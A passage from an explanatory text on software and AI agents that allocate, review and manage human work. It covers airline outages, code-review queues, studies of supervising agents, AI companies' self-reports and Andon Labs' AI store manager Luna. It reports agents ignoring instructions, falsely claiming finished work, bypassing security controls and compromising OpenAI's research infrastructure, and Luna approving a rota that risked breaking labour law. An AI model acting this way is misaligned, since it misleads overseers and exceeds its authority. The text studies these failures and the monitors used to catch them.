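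Delta Air Lines had similar trouble in July 2024, although this time the software did go down. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, and more than half of Delta's systems ran on Windows. Technicians had to repair and restart each affected system by hand. Koenig (2024) reported in *Delta still hasn’t totally recovered from the CrowdStrike outage* that the program that assigns pilots and flight attendants to flights was one of the hardest to restart.

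By the fourth day the program was running again, but it had a backlog. A crew-tracking tool couldn't process all the changes the outage had caused. Delta described its crews as "fully staffed and ready", so the problem was getting a full crew to each flight. Restarting the program doesn't update its record of where people have gone in the meantime. Staff working by hand would have needed the same information for a whole airline, on one of the busiest weekends of the summer.

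Delta cancelled more than 5,500 flights in those four days. United, the next worst affected, cancelled almost 1,500 but had nearly recovered by the fourth day. Delta expected to lose $380 million in sales (Schlangenstein, 2024, *Delta expects $380 million in lost sales from the CrowdStrike outage*). Its chief executive put the total cost at $500 million, which Chapman (2024) reported as covering lost revenue, compensation and hotels.

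### Waiting for the supplier

Delta's technicians could at least repair the airline's own computers, but Kronos customers had to wait because the service ran on the supplier's computers. TechTarget reported that Penn Highlands Healthcare told its employees the supplier couldn't say when the system would return, since it had to reactivate thousands of clients one at a time. Melgar pushed for UMass to be near the front of the line and believed it was among the first ten clients to get a usable system back. Even so, UMass couldn't use Kronos for its payroll again until 27 January.

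Melgar had called the supplier's failure "the most serious problem we have ever faced," but UMass remained a customer afterwards. "We have to be," he said, because replacing the system would take two years. The group was planning a backup as part of an upgrade to its payments system, but that would also take two years.

This dependence matters even without an attack on the supplier. Suppose only the supplier of Fay's dispatch software can correct the travel time for the road that floods. If the supplier refuses or charges too much, her company can threaten to leave, but the threat is weak if the company can't send out technicians without the software. Customers can improve their position in advance by keeping their own copies of the records and negotiating what the supplier must do in an outage.

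### Is this different from depending on electricity?

Dependence alone is a poor reason to worry about software. All organisations depend on tools that none of their users designed. Few offices could build a telephone, and most would lose more output from a power cut than from a failure of their rota program, yet the power company does not manage their staff. Giving up an old skill can also be sensible when keeping it would take daily practice, as in the roster office.

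Allocation software, unlike a power supply, decides who does what. In a power cut, a supervisor can still tell people to fetch torches, move the patients or go home. When allocation software fails, people who are ready to work may not know where to go, as happened to Southwest's pilots, and both they and their working equipment can sit idle.

Using dispatch software can also make a company less able to work without it. The software can cut off the conversations that kept Fay informed about the roads and the technicians, which electricity doesn't do. Her company may then find it harder to change or drop software that is bad for staff, which affects whether the company is still the operator in practice.

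Companies depended on whoever assigned the work before software did it. A company might have relied on a single dispatcher who kept everything in her head, and her sudden illness could have caused as much confusion there as a software failure. The attack on Kronos, by contrast, affected thousands of employers at once.

A fallback doesn't have to be as good as the software. In the example with Ana, Ben and Cho, the best assignment took 21 minutes of travel and the worst took 25. A printed list that sent each of them to a different job would add at most four minutes. Without the list, all three might drive to job 1, because it is the nearest job for each.

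## Inside AI companies: the people who review, approve and supply agents' work

In a software team that uses AI agents, the agents do much of the work and people check it, whereas dispatch software sends technicians to do the repairs. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, with limited human input. A developer states a goal, such as letting customers download their invoices. The agent reads the existing code, splits the job into parts, writes the changes and tests them. It may pass some parts to other agents.

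Suppose Gita works in such a team. In the morning she writes instructions for three agents. An hour later, one has a question about invoice formats, another needs permission to change a database, and the third has finished. She reads the finished code, finds a mistake and sends the code back. She also has to review some pull requests that her colleagues' agents wrote. A *pull request* is a proposed change to a team's shared code, which a colleague usually reviews before the team merges it into the product.

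By evening Gita may have done little except answer questions, review code and approve it. No agent can give her orders, but their output has determined most of what she did and when. Each approval also frees an agent to start another task, which will later give her more to review.

### When an agent should ask

An AI agent escalates when it hands a question, approval or physical task to a person. Suppose answering a question takes Gita three minutes, and a wrong guess by the agent would take her an hour to fix. If her answers are always right, the agent should ask whenever its guess has more than a 5% chance of being wrong, because 5% of an hour is three minutes. Before deleting customer records, it should ask even if the chance of error is tiny. Whoever sets these thresholds decides how much of Gita's day goes to questions. The thresholds work only if the agent can estimate its chance of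 error, which it may do badly.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) defines *over-escalation* as an agent asking unnecessarily, and *under-escalation* as an agent taking a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking. The experienced users it surveyed rated over-escalation among the least serious failures, averaging 1.93 on a five-point scale, and rated under-escalation as both serious and hard to notice. Gita sees every unnecessary question but not the ones an agent should have asked and didn't, so a quiet day may mean that the agents are doing well or that they are guessing.

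### How the agents' output sets the queue

Reviews pile up in a less obvious way than questions. A standard formula for the average time between a request's arrival and the end of its review is

*W* = 1/(*m* − *a*),

where *m* is the number of reviews Gita could do in a day if she did nothing else and *a* is the average number of requests that arrive in a day. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random times, that she takes them in order, and that most reviews are short while a few are long.

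Suppose she can do 10 reviews a day. With 4 requests a day, the average time is 1/6 of a day, or 80 minutes of an eight-hour day. If the team's agents raise output to 2.09 times its old level, 8.36 requests arrive and the average time becomes 1/1.64, or 0.61 days:

| Requests per day | Share of her day spent reviewing | Average time per request | Average number outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 0.17 days | 0.7 |
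| 8.36 | 84% | 0.61 days | 5.1 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |

The number of requests has roughly doubled, but each takes more than three and a half times as long to get through. Gita can still keep up on average, but requests sometimes arrive in bunches, and she now has little spare time to clear them. At 10 or more requests a day, the queue would keep growing.

The team can shorten the queue without hiring anybody. If a third of the requests skip human review, the average time falls to 0.23 days. If Gita spends half as long on each request, she can review 20 a day, and the average time falls to 0.09 days, about half of what it was before the agents arrived. A manager who looked only at waiting times would think the team had solved the problem.

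### A company that doubled its output

The multiplier of 2.09 comes from a mid-sized software company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their productivity with AI within a year and chose merged pull requests per engineer per month as the measure. The company gave the researchers its records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and took no part in the analysis. Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

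AI probably caused a good part of this rise. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to coworkers whose use didn't change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. But developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Some other methods also gave much smaller effects, and one of those estimates was too uncertain to rule out zero. Developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

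The whole company's output of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mostly by changing how it reviewed them:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
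| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number approved without comment roughly doubled. This is what one would expect if reviewers had less time for each request. It doesn't prove that they had stopped looking, because a reviewer can read a request carefully and approve it without comment.

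The delays also resemble Gita's. He and colleagues tracked the time from the first code to the merge and looked at the slowest tenth of pull requests. Among those that got a written human comment, the cutoff for the slowest tenth rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. Among all merged pull requests, the cutoff peaked near 66 hours and then fell because more of them bypassed this kind of review. These figures include the time spent writing code and describe the slow cases, so they can't be used to test the formula, which gives an average for review alone.

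Less human review did not lead to an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the earlier review had been unnecessary, or the automated reviewers were good enough to replace it. But neither measure would detect undiscovered defects or code that will be hard to change in two years. The study also covers only one company, which was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on it.

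The officer's target counted merges but not how thoroughly anyone had checked them, much as the call centre's formula gave little credit for solving problems. The developers' extra output seems to have been real, but reviewers read less closely, even though the target didn't require them to. He and his colleagues recommend also setting targets for the coverage and depth of review, and deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review.

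### What supervising an agent involves

A developer has usually supervised an agent for some time before its work reaches a colleague as a pull request. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers spend about 40 minutes on their own projects with the agents they normally used. The developers explained what they were doing as they worked, and afterwards drew diagrams of how they supervised. From these, the researchers derived seven stages:

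| Stage | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, the limits and the test of success |
| Monitor | Follows the agent's reasoning and changes as it works |
| Wait | Leaves it running and does something else |
| Review | Compares the finished work with what she wanted |
| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct |
| Manual fix | Makes the correction herself |
| Update assets | Records lessons in files that will guide later tasks |

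Park and colleagues started from an older framework by Thomas Sheridan, who studied people supervising machines such as autopilots and industrial robots. In his framework, the supervisor makes a plan and then translates it into commands. Developers can skip the translation because an agent can act on a plan in ordinary language. Waiting for the agent has also become a separate stage. One developer sometimes watched YouTube during it, while another planned and started more tasks, which explains how one person ends up with several agents' work to review at once.

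The researchers then analysed 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026, with 12,912 comments. Developers in these threads had to hold agents to the original intention, make sure the code did more than just work, and keep understanding code they hadn't written. Some agents changed the criteria for success partway through a task or added work nobody had requested. To catch this sooner, developers wrote down what an agent must not touch and what would count as finished.

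Many developers also had agents supervise other agents. In one case, a program passed messages between two agents. If anything odd happened, it froze the exchange and alerted the developer. This spared him most of the reading, but he then relied on the program to detect anything odd. Others kept some work for themselves. One developer periodically rewrote a risky piece of code without an agent to keep his knowledge of the system fresh, much as Bainbridge's plant controllers might have taken manual control for a short time in every shift.

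Park and colleagues chose threads with plenty of discussion of supervision, so the threads can show the variety of these practices but not how common each one is. The researchers also showed the 19 developers Sheridan's framework before asking for diagrams, which may have influenced the drawings. The study did not measure results, so it is unknown whether, for example, an extra hour of planning saves more than an hour of review.

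### Failures that a reviewer might miss

Mittal and colleagues studied what goes wrong when people delegate to agents. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and built a list of 23 types of failure. A language model then identified 6,623 reported failures in 4,367 of the posts. In the largest group, 15% of failures, the agent kept running without making progress. In 13% it ignored an explicit instruction, in nearly 12% it departed from the expected course, often a plan the user had approved, and in 10% it reported doing something it hadn't done.

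People post on Reddit about failures that surprise or annoy them, so these shares are a poor measure of how often each type happens. In July and August 2026 the researchers therefore showed written scenarios to 73 experienced users, each of whom judged five types of failure. How often a type appeared on Reddit was unrelated to how many of these users had experienced it. For instance, agents deferring to the user despite contrary evidence made up only about 1% of the failures on Reddit, but 15 of the 17 users who judged that scenario had experienced it.

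Across the 23 types of failure, users tended to rate the more serious ones as harder to notice. If they are right, review is less likely to catch the more serious failures. However, the researchers asked for opinions about scenarios and didn't test whether users could spot the failures. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than did people who could only imagine it. This difference may explain some of the pattern, since few users had come across failures such as an agent bypassing a security control.

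False reports are a particular problem for a reviewer who is short of time. One Reddit user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unfinished but reported that it was done. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the agent's summary is soft information, and the changed code is hard information that Gita can verify. One survey participant routinely checked the changes instead of trusting the summary. This takes longer, and a reviewer with five requests waiting will be tempted to read only the summary.

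Gita's role also changes from one request to the next. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) distinguish the person or institution that gives an agent its goal and authority from whoever approves or monitors its work on their behalf. Gita has both roles for her own three agents. When she reviews a colleague's pull request, she approves work towards a goal that somebody else set, and may first have to find out what the goal was. Zhu and Cai warn against treating a takeover button as proof that a person has effective control.

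### What Anthropic and OpenAI report about themselves

AI companies use their own models to help build new ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that people produced about four times as much with the company's newest model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

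Review limits these gains. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has already become the constraint inside the company, an example of Amdahl's law. Under this law, the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole can get. If writing code took 60% of the time needed for a change, and agents made the writing eight times faster, the change would take 0.4 + 0.6/8 = 0.475 of the old time, making the team about 2.1 times as fast. Even if the writing took no time, the team would be only 2.5 times as fast.

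Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed code change before it can be merged. The company estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. Its engineers had missed these bugs, so catching a third would be valuable, but Claude would have missed the rest too. Claude also wrote most of the code it checks. Some developers in the Reddit threads use models from different companies to review each other's work, because they expect each model to miss different mistakes.

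People at Anthropic still choose most of the goals, but Claude may be starting to influence the smaller decisions. The company picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour, and asked several models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion of the best model available in November 2025 51% of the time, and that of the best model available in April 2026 64% of the time. This suggests that researchers will have more and more reason to accept Claude's suggestions, which could then become defaults. It doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers in general, because the company selected moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

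Anthropic has claimed that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as of August 2026. OpenAI claims to have an "automated research intern", which its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both claims rest on the companies' own measurements, and both companies benefit from appearing to be ahead. Anthropic's claim describes a share of the work, while OpenAI's describes a level of ability, so they can't show which company has automated more.

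By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for nearly 25 hours for every eight hours that people worked, or 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Time that agents spend running without making progress also counts towards the total. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, while the top tenth used more than $7,000. Fortune (2026) reported that a few people seemed comfortable directing many agents, while most used them more sparingly and hesitantly.

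Over about six months, people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI counts these tasks as successes. Anthropic counts a session as successful only if Claude finished without needing corrections, and reports a rate of 76% for the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, so the two companies' success rates are not comparable. Both companies also use AI to judge whether their agents succeeded.

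OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. Its usage data are consistent with this, as high-level planning makes up very little of the text its agents produce. But a plan is much shorter than the code that carries it out, so an agent could influence priorities without writing much. There is better evidence that people can stop the work. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI stopped agents by temporarily shutting down the service it used for training, but only after discovering that they had already compromised its research infrastructure.

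Judging results also requires staff to understand them. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Another missed the small favours colleagues used to ask of each other, such as help getting a script to run. At OpenAI, researchers post fewer questions in one of the main technical support channels, and several teams have noticed fewer people coming to their help sessions. One of those teams has stopped holding the sessions so that it can work on other improvements. Asking an agent is faster, but colleagues who no longer ask each other for help may know less about each other's work when they have to review it.

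### People who grade the models

AI companies also pay contractors to label data and grade what models produce. Developers can train a model on these grades, which gives the graders some influence over how it behaves. The software that distributes and scores the contractors' work can also influence how they grade.

Suppose Hana and two other contractors each mark the same 100 answers as good or bad, and the company scores them by how often they agree with the majority. Ten of the answers contain an error that only Hana notices. Her score can reach 100% if she marks those ten as good, but only 90% if she marks them as bad. If the company reserved its better-paid tasks for people who score above 95%, she would earn more by ignoring the errors, and her grades would help train the model to repeat them.

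The company pays her per answer, which also gives her an incentive to rush. At a dollar per answer, she earns $10 an hour if she spends six minutes checking each one carefully, and $30 an hour if she glances at each for two minutes. An hourly wage would remove this incentive, but not the pressure to agree with the others.

The company could instead mix in answers that an expert has already graded, and score Hana on those. This would reward her for finding errors that the expert also found, but penalize her for finding errors that the expert had missed. To learn from her in those cases, the company would have to let her explain her grade and have another reviewer read the explanation, which would add to that reviewer's queue.

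## AI agents as managers: hiring, instructing and dismissing people

Gita's agents can fill her day with work, but they can't hire her, change her hours or recommend that her company dismiss her. An agent at a shop in San Francisco has done all three with human employees. The startup Andon Labs opened the shop, Andon Market, on 1 April 2026 and put an agent named Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, in charge. That summer, Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and people at Andon Labs dismissed the employee.

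The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes the company's claim that, to its knowledge, no AI boss had fired a human before. The Russian magazine Профиль's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека* points out that automated dismissals of gig workers came earlier. Andon Market was new in that a large language model had the role of manager and discussed the case in ordinary language with the people above it, so readers can trace who influenced whom from their messages.

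### What Andon Labs gave Luna

Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded Andon Labs in 2023. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), they signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, with instructions to open a store and make a profit. Luna chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours and commissioned a mural. According to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026), it runs the shop through security cameras, email, a phone line and the card. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that human attendants were greeting customers and restocking the shelves during the visit.

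Luna advertised for those attendants on the job site Indeed and held about 20 video interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each, with its camera off. It rejected computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience. When one applicant said they couldn't see a face, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. News Anyway writes that Luna "did not always conceal" what it was, which suggests that some applicants may not have known.

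Luna had hired three people by the time of the dismissal, an employee told Pirate Wires (*the first human fired by ai*, 2026). Luna also set their wages, and Success, a business magazine, reports that Luna offered women $2 an hour less than the man it hired. With so few employees, the difference might reflect their duties or experience. But since Luna set the pay, someone at Andon Labs would have had to compare the offers to notice the difference.

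Luna also used the cameras to supervise staff at Andon Market. According to Success, it changed the employee handbook after reviewing footage of an employee looking at a phone during a slow hour. Luna both monitored the employee and wrote the rule, whereas in a warehouse, software might flag the behaviour but a manager would have to write the rule.

Andon Labs kept several forms of control. A second system continuously compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts staff when Luna breaks a rule, so they can intervene through Slack. One employee, Leah Stamm, was Luna's main human contact. The company is also the legal employer of everyone in the shop and guarantees their pay. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", though it added "For now."

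Within those limits, Luna made many decisions without asking. *On Running a Real Business*, a post published in Luna's name, lists orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, deals with artists and changes to employees' schedules as decisions that no human approved first. When a checkout tool broke, Luna turned to "the Board," its name for the people at Andon Labs. In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna claimed to make the strategic decisions, with help from a board of advisers. A language model's description of its own independence is weak evidence, and the dismissal better shows how much Luna could do alone.

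### A lenient boss

Luna was a lenient manager before the dismissal. TechFeed's Japanese summary of a report by The Decoder gives combined figures for Luna and Mona, a second agent that runs a Stockholm café for Andon Labs. The two agents approved all 26 leave requests they received and gave no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals.

Luna once approved a seven-day working week that could have put Andon Labs in breach of California labour law. This is better evidence that it wasn't checking requests properly than its approval of all 26 requests, which may all have been reasonable.

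The lateness is harder to defend, but an agent could easily overlook it. When someone writes that they will be half an hour late on a quiet morning, a kind reply is often the right one. The problem appears only when somebody adds up the messages and finds that the same person has been late for 74% of their shifts. Andon Labs attributes the failure to a general weakness of current agents, which can follow detailed instructions but don't reliably act on their own or remember earlier decisions.

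Changing the model didn't solve this. In July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, an employee reported a half-hour delay, then went silent and opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna logged it as "no issue," according to News Anyway.

Employees disagreed about what it was like to work for Luna. One told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had, partly because his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity." He worried more that Luna couldn't make the shop profitable. Felix Carson also found Luna lenient, but he told TIME that working for it was "nauseating" and that he was there because he needed work, according to Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*.

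Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, describes staff having to correct Mona, the AI that managed them. Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove. When the baristas objected, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed its strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame."

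Mona was formally the manager, but the baristas knew what the kitchen could do. They could stop a bad idea by explaining why it wouldn't work, which Ana can't do when the dispatch software sends her past the nearest job. An agent that accepts corrections in ordinary language is easier to work around than a system that only issues assignments, and may also be easier to exploit.

### The dismissal, step by step

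According to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*, the case began when somebody asked whether the shop had basic workplace rules, and Luna wrote an employee handbook in response. Under its attendance policy, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness after that to reduced hours or dismissal. The handbook then "disappeared" from Luna's limited working memory.

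One employee began to arrive late almost every day, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late on a Sunday while working alone. On another morning, the employee promised to arrive at 10:45. Luna replied that this was no problem because the first hour was always quiet, and the employee clocked in at 11:08. TechFeed reports that Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. At this stage the employee was in effect deciding when the shop opened, and Luna was adjusting.

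Andon Labs' staff then told Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and proposed putting a verbal warning on record. It advised against dismissal because there was "no prior formal step on file," but offered to go further if staff thought it was giving something too little weight.

A staff member then told Luna that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place and asked it to "think about if this is really the right fit," a question Petersson later admitted to TIME was "leading." Luna reviewed the record and listed the employee's lateness, breaches of the spending rules, ignored instructions and general unreliability. It recommended parting ways but, according to TechFeed, also offered the alternative of a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan.

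People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and approved it. Before they carried it out, the employee left the shop unattended during a shift. Luna told the employee to turn around and come back, the only firm order it gave the employee during the affair. It also checked the front-door camera and reported to the Board that the shop was empty with its door open, adding that the incident supported "the separation already greenlit."

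Luna advised that the dismissal should take the form of a conversation, so a person had to conduct it.

Published accounts conflict on some of these details. Stan writes that Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months, which is hard to reconcile with Luna's own message that it had no formal step on file. Профиль, drawing on TIME's report, says the formal conversations took place offline. Most likely, people had been disciplining the employee in person and Luna had no record of it.

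Stan also names Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model behind Luna. Andon Labs, which is in the best position to know, said in its announcement that Luna was running on Claude Opus 4.8 at the time. NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* reproduces the announcement.

### Who was the manager?

Andon Labs' staff had more information about the case than Luna, which made the proposal. They knew about the earlier conversations, chose when to raise the matter, and worded the question that came before Luna changed its position. Their role therefore differed from that of Fay, who approves the dispatch software's assignments without having more information than the software. Someone who saw only the last two steps would think the two cases were alike, with Luna deciding and people approving.

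People at the lab had probably also formed a view already, since Petersson said afterwards that a human boss would have dismissed the employee much sooner. If so, Luna came close to merely approving their decision. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the lab had both the formal authority to dismiss and most of the real authority.

LobsterBlog goes further and argues that Luna complied only after the manager made clear that termination was the desired outcome. The published messages don't quite support this. They contain a leading question, but also new facts that would have been a good reason to change a recommendation based on their absence. Luna also offered an improvement plan, which left the lab a milder option.

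A fairer test would separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the question's wording. Andon Labs could give Luna the complete record and ask what, if anything, Luna should do about the employee. It could also ask Luna the same leading question about an employee who was nearly always on time. If Luna recommended dismissing that person too, its recommendation in the real case would mean very little.

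Luna had much more authority over everyday matters. It could approve a day off or change a rota without anyone's consent, and employees who were running late wrote to Luna. If we look at whom people take their requests to, as Aghion and Tirole suggest, Luna was the boss for shifts and leave. An employee worried about losing the job would have done better to talk to Andon Labs. When asked in *On Running a Real Business* whether it can fire people, Luna answers "technically yes," but at Andon Market it could only recommend dismissal.

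Petersson told Business Insider that the lab would have stepped in if Luna had made an illegal or unethical decision, and that it didn't need to because the dismissal was warranted. As with Fay and the hospital jobs, this safeguard works only if somebody notices which cases are serious. The staff did notice this one, although the employee had been late 17 times by then. Two or three people watching one small shop also have far more time per employee than a company would if agents managed a thousand of its shops.

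"Manager" is a fair description of part of what Luna did. It hired people, set their wages and hours, gave them instructions and watched them on camera. But it was bad at following up, which is a large part of a manager's work, and people at the lab did this for it.

### How much one shop can show

Andon Labs benefits from publicity about its agents, which is a reason to be careful with its claims. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) writes that the shop has "no clear purpose for existing beyond as a marketing tool" for the startup. Still, the company's account isn't especially flattering, since the company published its agent's failures. TIME also saw the management logs. The dismissed employee's side is missing because TIME got no reply to its request for comment.

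The shop's finances are weak evidence of how well Luna manages people. The shop's bank balance fell by $38,814, from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, and TIME attributed the drop partly to lenient management. But five months' rent comes to $37,500, which is almost as much as the whole drop, if it was paid from that account. The balance also depends on sales, whether wages came out of the same account, and how much Luna had spent on unsold stock, so a fall in the balance isn't the same as a loss. Reports agree only that the shop had made sales and wasn't yet profitable.

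### Replaying the decisions on other models

To find out whether Luna's recommendation was unusual, Andon Labs put the same case to seven models, three times each. It then did the same with a hiring decision. After the dismissal, Luna had looked for a replacement and found a candidate with several warning signs, including frequent changes of job. TechFeed gives the results:

| Situation | What the models recommended |
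|---|---|
| The late employee | Four of seven models chose dismissal all three times; one, GPT-5.6 Terra, never did |
| The candidate with warning signs | Hire, in 21 of 21 runs |
| The same candidate, after a reminder of the dismissed employee's conduct | Check references first, in 18 of 21 runs |
| The same candidate, after a paid trial shift, with no referee reached | Hire, in 17 of 21 runs |

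Every model at first recommended hiring the candidate, and some cited the many past jobs as a sign of broad experience. When Andon Labs reminded the models of what had gone wrong with the last employee, most recommended checking references. Luna then could not reach any referees, but still gave the candidate a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring them. Andon Labs had to require one successful reference check. None succeeded, so the candidate didn't get the job.

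The models could evidently recognize why references mattered once someone pointed it out, but most didn't keep to the requirement when the check failed. In both decisions, a person had to bring up the relevant fact. A company could write such conditions into its software, for example by blocking job offers until someone has confirmed a reference. It would then rely less on the agent's judgement, and the person who wrote the condition would be making part of the hiring decision.

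Andon Labs concluded that most models would have dismissed the employee, and that more capable models did so more consistently. Three runs per model are too few to measure this precisely. A model that recommends dismissal 70% of the time would do so in all three runs about a third of the time. Luna's main failure was not noticing the lateness without help. The replay can't show whether any of the models would have noticed it, because it started from a case that people had already put together.

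After an X user predicted that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, would not have fired the employee, Andon Labs tested it too. GPT-4o chose to fire the employee in 20% of runs. Critics had said the model agreed with users too readily, which might make it reluctant to dismiss anyone, but the replay can't establish whether this affected its choices.

Petersson fears that the trend will continue. He told TIME that developers increasingly train models "to be more ruthless and follow goals," and that people might not want to live in a future where such models can fire them. The replay is consistent with his claim but doesn't show ruthlessness. The employee had broken the shop's written rules many times, so a model that read the record more carefully would also be more likely to recommend dismissal. A better test of ruthlessness would be a case where dismissing somebody is profitable but unfair, such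 as a reliable employee who needs a month of sick leave.

### Which way should cases go?

Luna immediately referred a broken checkout tool to people but handled the employee's lateness itself. How well people and AI systems share work depends a good deal on which of them can tell when the other would do better.

Suppose a shop has to sort 100 customer complaints by type. An AI system correctly sorts 95% of the 80 that are easy for it and 50% of the 20 that are hard for it, for a total of 86. An employee named Ivo correctly sorts 80% of either kind.

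| Who handles the complaints | Easy ones right | Hard ones right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system alone | 76 | 10 | 86 |
| Ivo alone | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| The system, which passes its 20 hard ones to Ivo | 76 | 16 | 92 |
| Ivo, who passes half to the system without knowing which suit it | 70 | 13 | 83 |

When the system passes on the complaints it is unsure about, it and Ivo together do better than either alone. This would be true even if Ivo got only 60% right, because he would still sort 12 of the 20 hard complaints correctly, for a total of 88. When Ivo chooses which complaints to keep and can't tell which ones suit the system, the total is lower than if the system had sorted them all. If he could tell, he would keep the same 20 complaints and the total would again be 92.

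In a 2022 paper, Fügener, Grahl, Gupta and Ketter had people and an image-recognition system classify pictures. The combination did better than the system alone when the system passed pictures to people, but not when people passed pictures to the system. Passing pictures to people improved results even when those people were poor at the task. People tried to delegate sensibly but misjudged which pictures they could classify themselves. Reluctance to use AI didn't explain their bad delegation.

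This does not mean that AI systems should generally hand out work. An image classifier of that period dealt with one picture at a time and could attach a confidence score to each answer, whereas an agent that runs a shop has to recognise that there is a case to pass on at all. Each late arrival looked routine to Luna, so no single message gave it reason to be unsure. Someone at Andon Labs who remembered the earlier conversations was better placed to see the problem, and in that case a person had to be the one to notice it.

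### Hiring people by the task

An agent can also direct people without running a shop or employing permanent staff. RentAHuman, an online marketplace that opened in early 2026, lets AI agents find people for jobs that require a body, such as collecting a parcel or photographing a building. The agent posts a description of the task and the pay through a programming interface, which lets one piece of software send requests to another. A person takes the job and sends back evidence of having done it. Somebody could use such a service to divide a harmful plan into tasks that look innocent to each person who accepts one.

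Postings that arrive through the programming interface cannot all be counted as the work of independent AI agents, because the channel shows only that software sent them. Suppose Ivo wants a photograph of his shop window every Monday. He could write a short script that posts the same task each week, without using any AI. He could tell an agent to get the photographs, and the agent might choose the wording and the price, but the idea would be his. Or he could tell an agent to increase sales, and it might decide for itself that it needed photographs. All three postings could look the same to the marketplace and the photographer.

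The count could also miss agents that can operate a web browser, because they could fill in the website's ordinary form and their postings would look like a person's. The share of postings that come through the programming interface could therefore be higher or lower than the share that agents initiate.

An investigator trying to learn who directed the photographer would need Ivo's instructions to the agent, a record of anything he approved, and the name on the account that paid. Andon Labs had such records, so outsiders can tell that its staff asked Luna a leading question. The photographer has only a task description and a price, and may not know whom to ask if the money doesn't arrive.

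## Responsibility: who answers for a decision the software shaped

When software shapes a decision that turns out badly, one person may have caused the outcome, another may have been able to prevent it, and a third may answer for it by paying or losing a job, though these roles are easy to confuse.

Suppose Fay's dispatch software sends Cho to job 3 after heavy rain. The road has flooded and Cho has to turn back. By the time another technician gets there, a burst pipe has brought down the customer's ceiling.

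| | Contribution | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| The software's supplier | Left flooding out of the predicted travel times | Added flood warnings |
| Head office | Gave Fay 600 approvals a day | Given her fewer |
| Fay | Approved the assignment | Rejected it, if she had looked at it closely |
| Cho | Followed the instruction | Phoned before setting off |

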